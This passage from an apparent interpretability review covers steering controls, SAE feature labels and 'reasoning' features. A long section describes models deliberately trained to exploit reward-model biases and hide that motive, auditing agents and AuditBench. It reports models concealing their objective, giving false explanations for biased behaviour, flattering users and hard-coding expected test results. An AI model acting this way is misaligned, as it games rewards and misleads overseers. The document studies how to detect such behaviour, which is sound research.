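A direction can pass this kind of control when its effect is large. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 70B away from using tools. Average tool use was 0.235 with the main steering direction and 1.755 with one fitted to shuffled labels. A third direction, taken from a probe that separated the two kinds of text perfectly, gave 1.235, so the direction that best distinguished the texts was much less effective at steering the model.

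Other positive results have been compared only with random features, which is an easier comparison than with features chosen using shuffled labels. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction found by a truthfulness probe changed a model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of statements. Removing just 16 SAE features changed it on 12.1 per cent, against 0.7 per cent for random features. This difference is large, but removing features chosen using shuffled labels might reproduce part of it.

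### The model that passed

Llama-3.2-1B met the conditions that Eftekharizadeh set in advance. Replacing the hint's component moved the explanation's probabilities by 0.00047, with a margin from 0.00020 to 0.00075. The shuffled direction produced 16 to 23 per cent of that effect, and the random direction at most 4 per cent. The model met the conditions in all three repetitions of the controls.

Erasing the component gave no such result. The effect was 0.0018 on an earlier set of questions, with a margin above zero, but −0.0006 on the final test, with a margin that included zero. Stopping after the earlier questions would have meant reporting an effect that the final test did not reproduce.

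The edits in the successful comparison differed in size, and a larger edit might well have a larger effect whatever information it carries. All the directions have length 1, but each edit changes the activation by the difference between the two runs along the chosen direction, and that difference varies. In Llama-3.2-1B, the edit along the hint direction was about three times as large as the one along the shuffled direction and twelve times as large as the one along the random direction.

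If an edit's effect grows in proportion to its size, a rough calculation suggests that enlarging the shuffled edit to match the real one would raise its share of the effect from 0.16–0.23 to about 0.4–0.65. The rule required the top of the margin to be below 0.5, so the test would probably fail. Eftekharizadeh did not rescale anything after seeing the result, which was the right decision for a test with fixed rules, and reported the difference in size along with the pass. A new experiment could make the edits the same size from the start.

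Besides the unequal edits, switching the hint changes both which option the expert named and whether the expert agrees with the answer. This is because the answer under discussion is always X, so a hint for X agrees with it and a hint for X′ contradicts it. A model might begin its explanation differently when it has to defend an answer against an expert, even if it doesn't use which option the expert named. This problem applies to every result in the experiment, including the small effect of changing the hint in the prompt.

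Fixing the answer at a third option, Y, could separate the two, since hints for X and X′ would both contradict it. But the model would then be explaining an answer that neither hint had caused. The present design already has a milder version of this problem, because when the model resisted the hint, the prompt still presents X as its answer, and the explanation defends a choice the model didn't make.

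Passing the test also reveals very little about what a user would read. Eftekharizadeh had the models write out their explanations after each edit, always taking the most likely next token. The edits reliably shifted the probabilities, but the shifts were too small to change which token was most likely, so nearly all the explanations came out word for word the same.

### Why a failed test means "not established"

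Eftekharizadeh applies different standards to positive and negative results. A positive result has to exceed its control, with edits of comparable size and a contrast that isolates what the claim names. A negative result shows only that the test did not establish the claim. The standards differ because a researcher can show that an explanation uses the hint by demonstrating one route, but would have to rule out every route to show that it doesn't, and each of these tests covers only a few.

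The erasure experiment removes one direction at one token in an early layer, but the expert's sentence stays in the prompt, so the explanation can still draw on it directly through attention. The hint may also affect the explanation through several tokens together, through a later layer, or in a form that no single direction captures. None of the three tests would reliably detect these routes.

Erasing one direction may not remove the information, even at the edited location. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation that holds the same value twice, $h = (y, y)$. If a researcher erases the first copy, a probe that uses that copy fails, but a new probe can use the second copy, and so can the model.

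The same thing happens in trained models. Jiang studied small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. In one network, a probe could read the running result with 98.7 per cent accuracy. After Jiang erased the probe's direction, a newly fitted probe scored 98.8 per cent. On this task and a similar one, erasing a single direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9 per cent, which many researchers would take as a sign that the networks don't use the information.

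Jiang then kept fitting new probes and erasing their directions until probes could read little or nothing. In nine of ten cases, this removed between 78 and 98 per cent of the networks' above-chance accuracy, while erasing the same number of random directions removed at most 4 per cent, so the networks had depended on the information all along. Refitting the probe after Eftekharizadeh's edit would take little compute and would show whether the edit had removed the hint from that token or only one copy of it.

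A test that leaves a claim "not established" can still be informative. For Qwen3-1.7B, the margin on erasing the hint's direction runs from −0.3 to 0.3 per cent of the effect of changing the hint. This nearly refutes the narrow claim that the explanation relies heavily on this direction at this token, but it barely counts against the broad claim that the explanation uses the hint somehow. The attribution test rules out much less, because it could not reliably find even a known route.

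Patching can give a clear positive result when the text comes before the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) patched activations at the steps of a model's own chain of thought, in problems where changing a step should switch the answer to a specific other entity. In Qwen3-4B, 76.9 per cent of the steps passed, compared with 11.3 per cent for patches at random positions. Editing the text of the steps, the usual test without access to activations, gave 88.2 per cent, which made the chain of thought look somewhat more faithful. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8 per cent of the steps passed patching, and the rate fell from 68 per cent on two-step problems to 30 per cent on six-step problems.

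That test has an advantage over the one with the expert's hint because, like the swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento", its predicted result is one specific output that a general disturbance would rarely produce. The post hoc explanations hardly ever name the hint, so there is no particular word to look for when a patch succeeds, and Eftekharizadeh had to look for small shifts in the probabilities of whatever follows "Because". If the hint pointed to a reason as well as an option, the explanation might include that reason in a recognisable form. Researchers could then transplant the states from a run with a different reason and see whether the explanation changes to match.

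## Whether features labelled as reasoning respond to reasoning or to its vocabulary

Eftekharizadeh knew what the hint direction was meant to represent because the experiment supplied the hint. But the labels of most SAE features are guesses based on the texts that activate them, so they need testing like any other explanation. Testing is especially important for labels such as "reflection" and "reasoning", because a feature that actually tracked a model's reasoning could help show when its written reasoning is unfaithful.

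### How a language model labels a feature

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers usually have another language model do it. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read snippets of text and a neuron's activation on each token, then wrote a short description such as "days of the week". It then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on ten snippets, and the researchers scored the label by how well the predicted activations correlated with the real ones.

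A year later, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, developed a cheaper method. They gave a language model a label and several sentences, and asked it which sentences would activate the feature. They estimated that labelling 1.5 million features this way would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

They also found that labels based only on a feature's strongest examples were too narrow. For example, if a feature is active on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", but its strongest examples all contain "don't", the label will leave out "won't". The opposite mistake, a label that is too broad, such as "the word *stop*", is harder to detect because random text rarely contains "stop" in the other contexts where the label would be wrong.

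Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five of the ten scoring snippets are the neuron's strongest examples, which all contain "2000", and the other five are random. If a share $n$ of all snippets contains "2001", the chance that the scoring reveals the mistake is

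$$1 - (1-n)^5$$

If $n$ is 0.1 per cent, this is about 0.5 per cent. The label would nearly always get full marks, even though half of it is false.

To measure how often this matters, Huang and colleagues took 300 neuron labels with scores of at least 0.8, which fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons reached. They had a language model write sentences containing examples of what each label covered, and they searched a large body of text for other sentences that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons were active on 64 per cent of the strings that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50 per cent of the strings that activated the neurons. Within this group, the original score did not predict accuracy (the correlation was −0.1).

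### When a unit is active and what it causes

Huang and colleagues distinguish this observational test from an intervention test. If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, researchers should be able to run the model on "The year after 2023 is", set the neuron to the value it takes for the year 2000, and get the answer 2001.

They tried such swaps with groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, with the exception of numbers, swapping the neurons with the highest-scoring labels worked about as well as swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words worked much better, but they found no task in which swapping a single neuron could change the answer.

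This is a demanding test for a single neuron. If a model spreads the year over hundreds of neurons, each neuron's label could be accurate even though changing that neuron alone wouldn't change the answer. The failure therefore shows only that the labels are a poor guide to which neurons to edit, and they may still correctly describe when the neurons are active.

A feature can also have a clear effect without an obvious pattern of activity. EleutherAI describes one in a Pythia model that is active on assorted function words and punctuation but promotes "she" and "her". A label based only on the text where the feature is active would miss this effect.

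### Features for "wait" and "maybe"

The best-known claim about reasoning features comes from *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025), which studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason on texts written by DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1 often write words such as "maybe", "but" and "wait" while working on a problem. The researchers suspected that these words mark moments of reasoning inside the model, so they chose ten that appear much more often in DeepSeek-R1's writing than in ordinary worked solutions.

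They then scored each SAE feature by how much of its activity falls near those words. Let $\mu_i(R)$ be feature $i$'s average activation from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i(\bar R)$ its average elsewhere. The score is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i(\bar R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\bar R)}$$

where $H_i$ is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and falls towards 0 if it responds to only one. The exponent $\alpha$, set at 0.7, controls how much this matters. The researchers took the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536, read examples of each, and kept 46 that they interpreted as uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

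The score starts from vocabulary, so it can't show that the features represent anything more. Galichin and colleagues rely on steering to show this. They tried all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and continued with the nine that most improved accuracy and one that shortened the model's reasoning. Seven of these ten gave fairly consistent improvements on three benchmarks. The largest came from feature 61104, which raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent. Another feature lengthened the model's reasoning by 20.5 per cent on MATH-500.

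The AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is four more correct answers. Most of the 46 features had little effect on accuracy in the first trial, and eight reduced it. The gains on MATH-500 are probably too high because the researchers used that benchmark to choose the features. The steering also added twice each feature's maximum activation, which is far outside its natural range.

A comparison with steering other features at the same strength would help. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) includes such a comparison in its design for steering a feature linked to surprise in conversation, with random conversational and random non-conversational features as controls.

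Galichin and colleagues also argue from when the features appear. They trained an SAE on the base model, before it had learned to reason, and found none of the 46 features. They found 4 per cent after training the SAE further on reasoning text, and 51 or 60 per cent when they used both the reasoning model and reasoning text, depending on which they introduced first. This is some evidence that the features are not plain word detectors, since the base model can read "wait" too. But the last condition is the closest to the one in which the researchers originally found the features. They acknowledge that training may have rotated an existing feature enough for their method to miss it.

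Later results also suggest caution about the selection method. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that only 33 per cent of the features chosen by ReasonScore in the same kind of Llama model, and 27 per cent in Qwen3-8B, could control a reasoning strategy. Selecting features by the words they promote raised these figures to 61 and 52 per cent. *Resa* (2025) used SAEs from different layers to train reasoning models and got its best result from a layer with no identified reasoning features, although its method of identifying them differed from ReasonScore. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) nevertheless cites the ReasonScore features as "direct evidence" of internal reasoning mechanisms.

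### Trigger words in ordinary text

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether features labelled as reasoning respond to reasoning or to its usual wording. They required a genuine reasoning feature to be more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on other text that merely borrows phrases from reasoning, and to stay active on reasoning rewritten in different words.

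They began, as many earlier studies do, by comparing written reasoning with ordinary text. They took 1,000 passages of reasoning, either about hard maths problems or about general questions, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each cut to 64 tokens. For every feature, they recorded the highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. They kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ as candidates.

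The candidate features depended heavily on which reasoning texts the researchers used. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for maths were also in the top 100 for general questions. If these features represented reasoning in general, the two lists should overlap much more.

Next, the researchers found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They put three tokens at the start, scattered them, or replaced other words with them, and also tried common two- and three-token sequences. They measured the increase in activation with Cohen's $d$ again and kept the result from the method that produced the largest increase. A $d$ of at least 0.2 counted as a response, and at least 0.8 as a large one.

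They repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the reasoning texts or the method of ranking features. In each configuration, up to 20 of the features that didn't respond went on to a second test with written counterexamples.

| Model | Configurations | Any response | Large response | Features in second test | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 45–83% | 23–54% | 117 | 0 |
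| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 72–90% | 39–66% | 91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 59–77% | 25–46% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 67–83% | 26–37% | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 43–46% | 6–8% | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 43–56% | 1–2% | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, other rankings | 2 | 95–96% | 59–65% | 9 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues report that 45 to 90 per cent of features respond in the first test, but that range covers only the first three rows. Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43 to 96 per cent. The column for large responses better shows how many features are little more than word detectors, because a $d$ of 0.2 is only a fifth of a standard deviation. By that measure, the result is strong for Gemma 3 and very weak for Gemma 2.

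A feature can respond to the inserted words without becoming as active as it is on reasoning text. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the inserted words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features probably explain much of the similarity between the averages.

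### Counterexamples written by a language model

For the second test, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a feature's strongest tokens and examples and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote ordinary text that fitted the guess and paraphrased the feature's strongest reasoning examples. An ordinary text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above half its maximum on the reasoning examples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the feature's activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum. The process stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds.

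One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on a passage that works out how many stickers Jane has left, with phrases such as "Initially, I need to". It was also active on a passage about stocking a break room with coffee that used words like "effectively" and "thoroughly". When Gemini rewrote the sticker passage without the first-person planning but kept the numbers and the subtraction, the feature was barely active. "Methodical first-person planning" seems a much better label than "reasoning".

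None of the 248 features in the 14 main configurations, or the 126 tested in the other eight, met the researchers' definition. Gemini made the final judgement after seeing all the evidence, and reported high confidence for 236 of the 248. The high-confidence rate was lowest for the DeepSeek model on maths (14 of 20), where the SAE was the one Galichin and colleagues had trained. Ma and colleagues chose their candidates with a contrastive method, not ReasonScore, so this isn't a direct test of the 46 features.

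Since no feature passed, it is also unclear whether any could, and Ma and colleagues have no positive case like Che and Li's agreement features. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three successes, so even a useful feature might fail. Running the same test on features with simpler labels, such as "Texas", would show how strict it is.

Some of the other counterexamples are more debatable than the coffee and sticker pair. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, the writer works out whether a car's tyres need air by checking the recommended pressure and looking for a tyre that seems low. That is simple reasoning about a physical task, so a reasoning feature arguably should respond to it.

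A more fundamental limit is that the model only reads these passages, and it can read a calculation without doing one. The tests therefore show what kind of text activates a feature, but not whether the feature helps the model solve a problem itself.

### Why sparsity favours the word

Ma and colleagues also offer a reason to expect word detectors. They represent an activation during reasoning as

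$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The random part stands for the many ways of phrasing and organising the same reasoning. They assume an ideal SAE that has a feature for every one of these directions, and choose the feature values that minimise the usual sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, with $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty. The penalty moves every value towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any value smaller than that. The cue keeps the value $a - \lambda/2$ if $a$ is large enough. But each of the other values is typically only about $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so with many directions nearly all of them disappear. The expected squared length of what survives is at most

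$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. For example, let $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $k-1 = 100$. The cue and the variation start out equally strong. The cue keeps a value of 0.75, while the variation keeps at most 1.4 per cent of its squared length.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the cue has a stable direction and the rest of the reasoning doesn't. If the same direction recurred whenever the model backtracked, for example, the same argument would favour a feature for backtracking. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that has no stable direction, but whether reasoning lacks one is an empirical question. The researchers reasonably present the model as a simplified motivation for their experiments.

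### Words that are part of the reasoning

The distinction between reasoning and its vocabulary could be called artificial, because a reasoning model does much of its work by writing, and writing "wait" may prompt it to check the previous step. Ma and colleagues accept that words and reasoning are often coupled, but they claim that a sparse feature tends to capture the simple part of that combination. They don't rule out features that respond to both, or reasoning spread over many features.

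On this account, steering can lengthen the reasoning without changing any representation of reflection. It makes the model more likely to write "wait", and the model then continues as it usually does after that word. The account draws on earlier work in which simple changes to the wording also improved benchmark scores. A natural control would be to insert "wait" directly, without steering. If this gave the same improvement, there would be no need to suppose that the feature does more than make the word more likely.

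Extra rounds of checking can't easily explain Galichin and colleagues' best result, because feature 61104 improved the scores on all three benchmarks while making the model's reasoning slightly shorter. The gain might be due to chance, since there were so few AIME problems.

Ma and colleagues steered three of their own candidate features in Gemma 3 12B, also at twice the maximum activation, and none improved the scores. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but some were large. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, steering one feature reduced accuracy from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. Guessing among the four options would give about 25 per cent, so the model probably often failed to give an answer in a usable form. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) found a similar side effect in another DeepSeek model, where suppressing the most active features disrupted the formatting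 of answers. A fall in accuracy, like a rise, is therefore poor evidence that a feature carries reasoning.

A better contrast would keep the words the same. Researchers could collect passages in which the model writes "wait" and then corrects a mistake, and others in which it writes "wait" and carries on as before. Unlike a feature for the word, a feature for reflection should have different values in the two sets, and should make corrections more likely when its value is copied from the first set into the second.

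### Features moved between prompts

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B school maths problems in two formats, one with only the problem and one with three examples solved step by step before it. They recorded the residual stream at layer 2 on the prompt's last token, replaced some of the SAE features in the run without examples with their values from the run with examples, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

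In Pythia-2.8B, the swap consistently raised this figure. With the larger of two SAE sizes, replacing two features raised it by more than 3.2, which makes the correct answer about 25 times as likely. In Pythia-70M, the swap did not reliably help and often made the correct answer less likely. Chen and colleagues called this a "scale threshold" in the 2025 preprint, but the published version describes it only as a contrast between two sizes, which is all that results from two models can support.

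The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes the larger model's reasoning more faithful. The experiment gives little support for this, because they took their measurement before the model had written any reasoning. They moved the effect of having worked examples in the prompt, which could include making numbers in general more likely to come next, including many wrong answers. Comparing the correct number with a wrong one would remove this part of the effect.

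The choice of features also mattered little. Chen and colleagues ranked features by how much they differed between the two runs, yet random features often worked better than the top-ranked ones. In one comparison, random features produced a gain of 4.3, while the top-ranked ones produced 1.2. They infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Part of the gain may also come from replacing the original activation with the SAE's approximation of it, which happens whichever features they swap. Passing the activation through the SAE without swapping anything would show how large that part is.

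The swap itself may be flawed, because the researchers trained separate SAEs for the two formats and there is no reason for feature 500 in one to match feature 500 in the other. If each run went through its own SAE, the exchanged values belonged to unrelated features. The labels don't help identify those features either. In Pythia-2.8B, the average label score was 0.056 with the examples and −0.013 without them. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are close to zero, and Huang and colleagues found serious errors even in explanations that scored above 0.8 on the same scale.

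Nobody has run the word-insertion test on these features. It would need some adapting because Chen and colleagues recorded only the last token. If both prompts end the same way, a feature that responds only to its own token would have the same value there in both runs. Researchers could instead keep the three examples but shuffle their steps, or replace the solutions with text that uses the same words and numbers without solving anything. If copying features from these prompts gave the same gain, the features would encode the format or vocabulary of the examples. They could still affect the answer, but that would not justify calling them reasoning features. If only the coherent solutions helped, and the gain was specific to the correct number, the case for reasoning would be much stronger.

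## A model trained to hide its motive, where the true explanation was known

In most of the cases so far, nobody knew the true explanation of the behaviour beforehand. In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and other researchers at Anthropic published a case where they did know it, because they had trained the motive into the model themselves. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. Reward models are biased towards some things people don't want, and a model trained on their scores may learn to exploit those biases.

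### How the model got its motive

The researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which lists 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on most of these biases, holding a few back as a test. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motive when users asked.

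The reason for calling this a motive is the model's behaviour on the biases held back from training. One of these is that reward models supposedly give higher scores to a poem followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. The researchers never trained the model to write such rhymes, but Lindsey and colleagues report that it wrote them more often as training on the other biases went on. It also became more likely to exploit new biases described only in the prompt. Neither change would be expected if the model had learned only a set of separate habits. This is good evidence that the training produced one general motive, but the researchers know for certain only how they trained the model.

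### A feature active in every chat

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining text. That text included the invented documents but no conversations between a user and an assistant. On this kind of text, one feature was active almost exclusively at mentions of the Oxford study or the biases it describes.

They then wrote 100 short questions and statements and gave each to the model twice, once formatted as a chat with the assistant and once as plain text. The feature was active in all 100 chats but only one of the plain versions. The exception was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five other features that seemed related to the biases showed the same pattern less clearly. They were active in 19 to 100 per cent of the chats and at most 3 per cent of the plain versions.

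The words are the same in both versions, so the topic can't explain the difference. The model is about to write as the assistant only in the chat version. This suggests that training attached the idea of the biases to the assistant role, so that the idea is active whatever the user asks about. This explanation is more convincing because the transcoder was trained on text that contained no chats, so it could not have learned a feature for the chat format that the researchers then mislabelled.

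But the transcoder has to represent chats using features it learned from other text. The invented documents are about AI assistants and how developers train them, so a feature for those documents might be the nearest match for any chat, even in a model without the motive. Researchers could check this by running the transcoder on the same 100 chats, using the model from before it learned to exploit the biases. If the feature were already active there, the contrast would be weak evidence about the motive. Lindsey and colleagues don't describe such a comparison.

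A feature that is active in every chat also can't explain on its own why the model adds a rhyme to a poem but not to a list of law schools. It could still represent a motive, because people also have motives that they act on only occasionally. In the attribution graph for a poem, the bias features and a group of poetry features together activate features for adding something to a finished text, so the topic determines how the model acts on a constant motive.

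### Inhibiting the bias features

Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for three responses that exploited a bias, and then inhibited the bias features in the model.

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normal | Bias features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem | no | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 | no | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote | yes | 56% | 0% |
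| Best ingredient for a soup, in one word | yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The second and third rows come from the same prompt. A user asked for some top law schools, and the model listed five and then changed the subject. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from the end of the list. In 21 of them, the model told the user to call 9-1-1 about any crime they witnessed, and in 28 it encouraged the user to vote. When the researchers inhibited the bias features, the model gave the 9-1-1 advice in three continuations and never encouraged the user to vote.

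The poem figures are a little harder to interpret because the model added a rhyme in about 85 per cent of its responses overall, but the starting figure for the intervention is 48. Lindsey and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower figure may refer to one particular way of beginning the rhyme.

Inhibiting the same group of features reduced rhymes, emergency calls and voting. These results are persuasive because the three behaviours share no vocabulary, but the documents list them all as things that reward models rate highly. The model had never been trained on two of the three, so a learned habit is a poor explanation for those two.

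Still, a drop is weaker evidence than a change to a specific predicted output, like "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment. The bias features are active in every chat, so inhibiting them could disrupt the assistant more generally, including any tendency to add remarks after an answer. A good control would inhibit other features that are active in every chat, by the same amount. It would also help to give the bias features their usual chat values in a plain-text prompt for a poem. If they carry the motive, the model should start adding rhymes there too.

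The soup question gave a different result. In its graph, the bias features contribute only weakly to "Chocolate". Stronger paths run to it from features for herbs and other ordinary ingredients, bypassing the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model had also learned a "hardwired" habit of mentioning chocolate whenever recipes come up. Steering against the bias features was still enough to change the answer, so the motive made some difference. Wanting to please the reward model therefore only partly explains the chocolate, but it explains the extra rhyme much better.

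### Four teams that didn't know the answer

Lindsey and colleagues knew which motive they were looking for. Anthropic had given the model to four teams of researchers in a blind audit to test whether they could discover the motive without being told. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, adds that this success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the one team without such data failed.

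The teams' tools included SAEs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools that succeeded in this auditing game did so by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. For example, an SAE feature for reward-model bias could lead an auditor to the invented documents, which describe the biases outright. This is a good way to audit a model, but it works only if such documents exist and the auditor can search them. Four teams are also too few to separate the contribution of the SAEs from that of the data or the people involved.

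Language models can repeat the audit many times because each run starts without the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Both figures may be somewhat high because the researchers also used this audit while developing the agent. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to success.

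In later trials, Anthropic trained SAEs on generic text that left out the invented documents, and gave the auditing agent no access to the training data. With these SAEs, the agent won less than 3 per cent of the time. It won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a new tool, a language model trained to describe activations in words. But the tool started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the invented documents even though the text used to train it as a tool did not contain them.

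The transcoder containing the bias feature was trained on text that described the biases, and SAEs trained without that text barely helped the auditing agent. The feature may well help produce the model's behaviour. But a researcher investigating a motive that no document describes would probably have a much harder search, and might not recognise the right feature even after finding it.

### The same motive in an open model

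In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They trained it on the same invented documents, then trained it to prefer responses that exploited the biases, and finally trained it to conceal its objective.

The model explained the same behaviour truthfully before the concealment training and falsely afterwards, and such pairs of explanations are rare. A user asked why it had given a figure both as a percentage and as odds of 1:28. Before the training, the model attributed this to biases in reward models and mentioned the Oxford study. Afterwards, it called the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". An automated questioner that adapted to the model's replies almost never got the final version to confess.

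Two indirect methods had worked to some extent on the original Claude model. It revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2 per cent of samples when researchers made it write the user's next message, and in 11.4 per cent when it continued a third-person text about the assistant. Both methods failed almost completely on the Llama version.

Even when the model gave the true explanation, that doesn't prove it could examine its own motive. It had learned from documents that described reward models as having these biases, so it could have applied that information to itself, as a well-informed outsider might.

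Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give further reasons for doubt. They asked the Llama version a series of yes-or-no questions, including eleven for which a truthful answer would have revealed part of its objective. It answered only three of the eleven truthfully. Two of those answers were that it had a hidden objective and that it had a goal it was not meant to disclose, but the original Llama, which has no such objective, gave the same two answers. The trained model also claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world, but denied having a secret objective.

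Cooney and colleagues conclude that this model may be unable to introspect on its objective. If so, a denial that contradicts its features may not be a lie. The concealment training could have taught it to withhold information it has, or just to give a harmless answer to this type of question.

Training a model to disclose its behaviour has only partly helped. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour when asked. They then added these weights to the Llama version and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the extra weights, but never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model.

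One possible reason is that the extra weights had learned to report one behaviour per model rather than the common cause of several. Another is that the Llama version has less of a common cause to report. Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether the Llama version would exploit a new bias described in the prompt more when the text attributed the bias to a reward model than to someone else. Over training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points in the original Claude model but only slightly in Llama, within the margin of error. The true explanation is therefore less certain for Llama.

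The internal evidence from this model partly addresses the concern about the invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues used a public SAE that Goodfire had trained on ordinary Llama 3.3, so the SAE had learned nothing from those documents. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn, number 30277, became active wherever a response exploited a bias. It was active on unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations and encouragement to vote, and on the documents' descriptions of the biases.

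But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms and discussions of machine learning. An auditor who saw its usual label would have had little reason to suspect a hidden motive, and Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped. They also don't describe inhibiting it, so it is associated with the biased behaviour but may not contribute to it.

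### Documents and demonstrations

*AuditBench* allows a more direct test of whether written descriptions make a planted behaviour easier to find. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. Within each half, each model also received one of two kinds of concealment training, one more effective than the other.

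An auditing agent investigated every model with a range of tools. On average across the tools, it identified the behaviour in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training. Among models with the weaker concealment training, tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned from conversations. This supports the suspicion that the documents made the bias feature in Anthropic's model easier to find.

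SAEs gave little benefit in any group. At best, they helped the agent discover that a model was biased against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16 without them, but with several other tools the agent discovered this in 14 or 15. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong clue, but the agent usually kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The most successful tool overall needed no access to activations. It gave the model many pieces of raw text to continue outside the chat format, and the agent using it succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs.

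*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for SAEs. The study planted three objectives in a Mistral and a Qwen model: advertising a fictional dessert, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. It then trained SAEs on the part of the activations not explained by features shared with other models. In all six runs, a feature for the planted objective ranked first.

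The ranking compared responses that showed the objective with ones that didn't, so the researchers had to know beforehand which were which. Each of these objectives also has a distinctive vocabulary. A feature for the name of a dessert would rank just as high if the model often mentioned the dessert without aiming to promote it.

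## Whether reading activations improves explanations of everyday behaviour

Most of the behaviour people want explained has no planted cause. For example, a model might misdescribe a few lines of code or turn a comedy into a story of decline, probably because of something in the conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help explain such behaviour.

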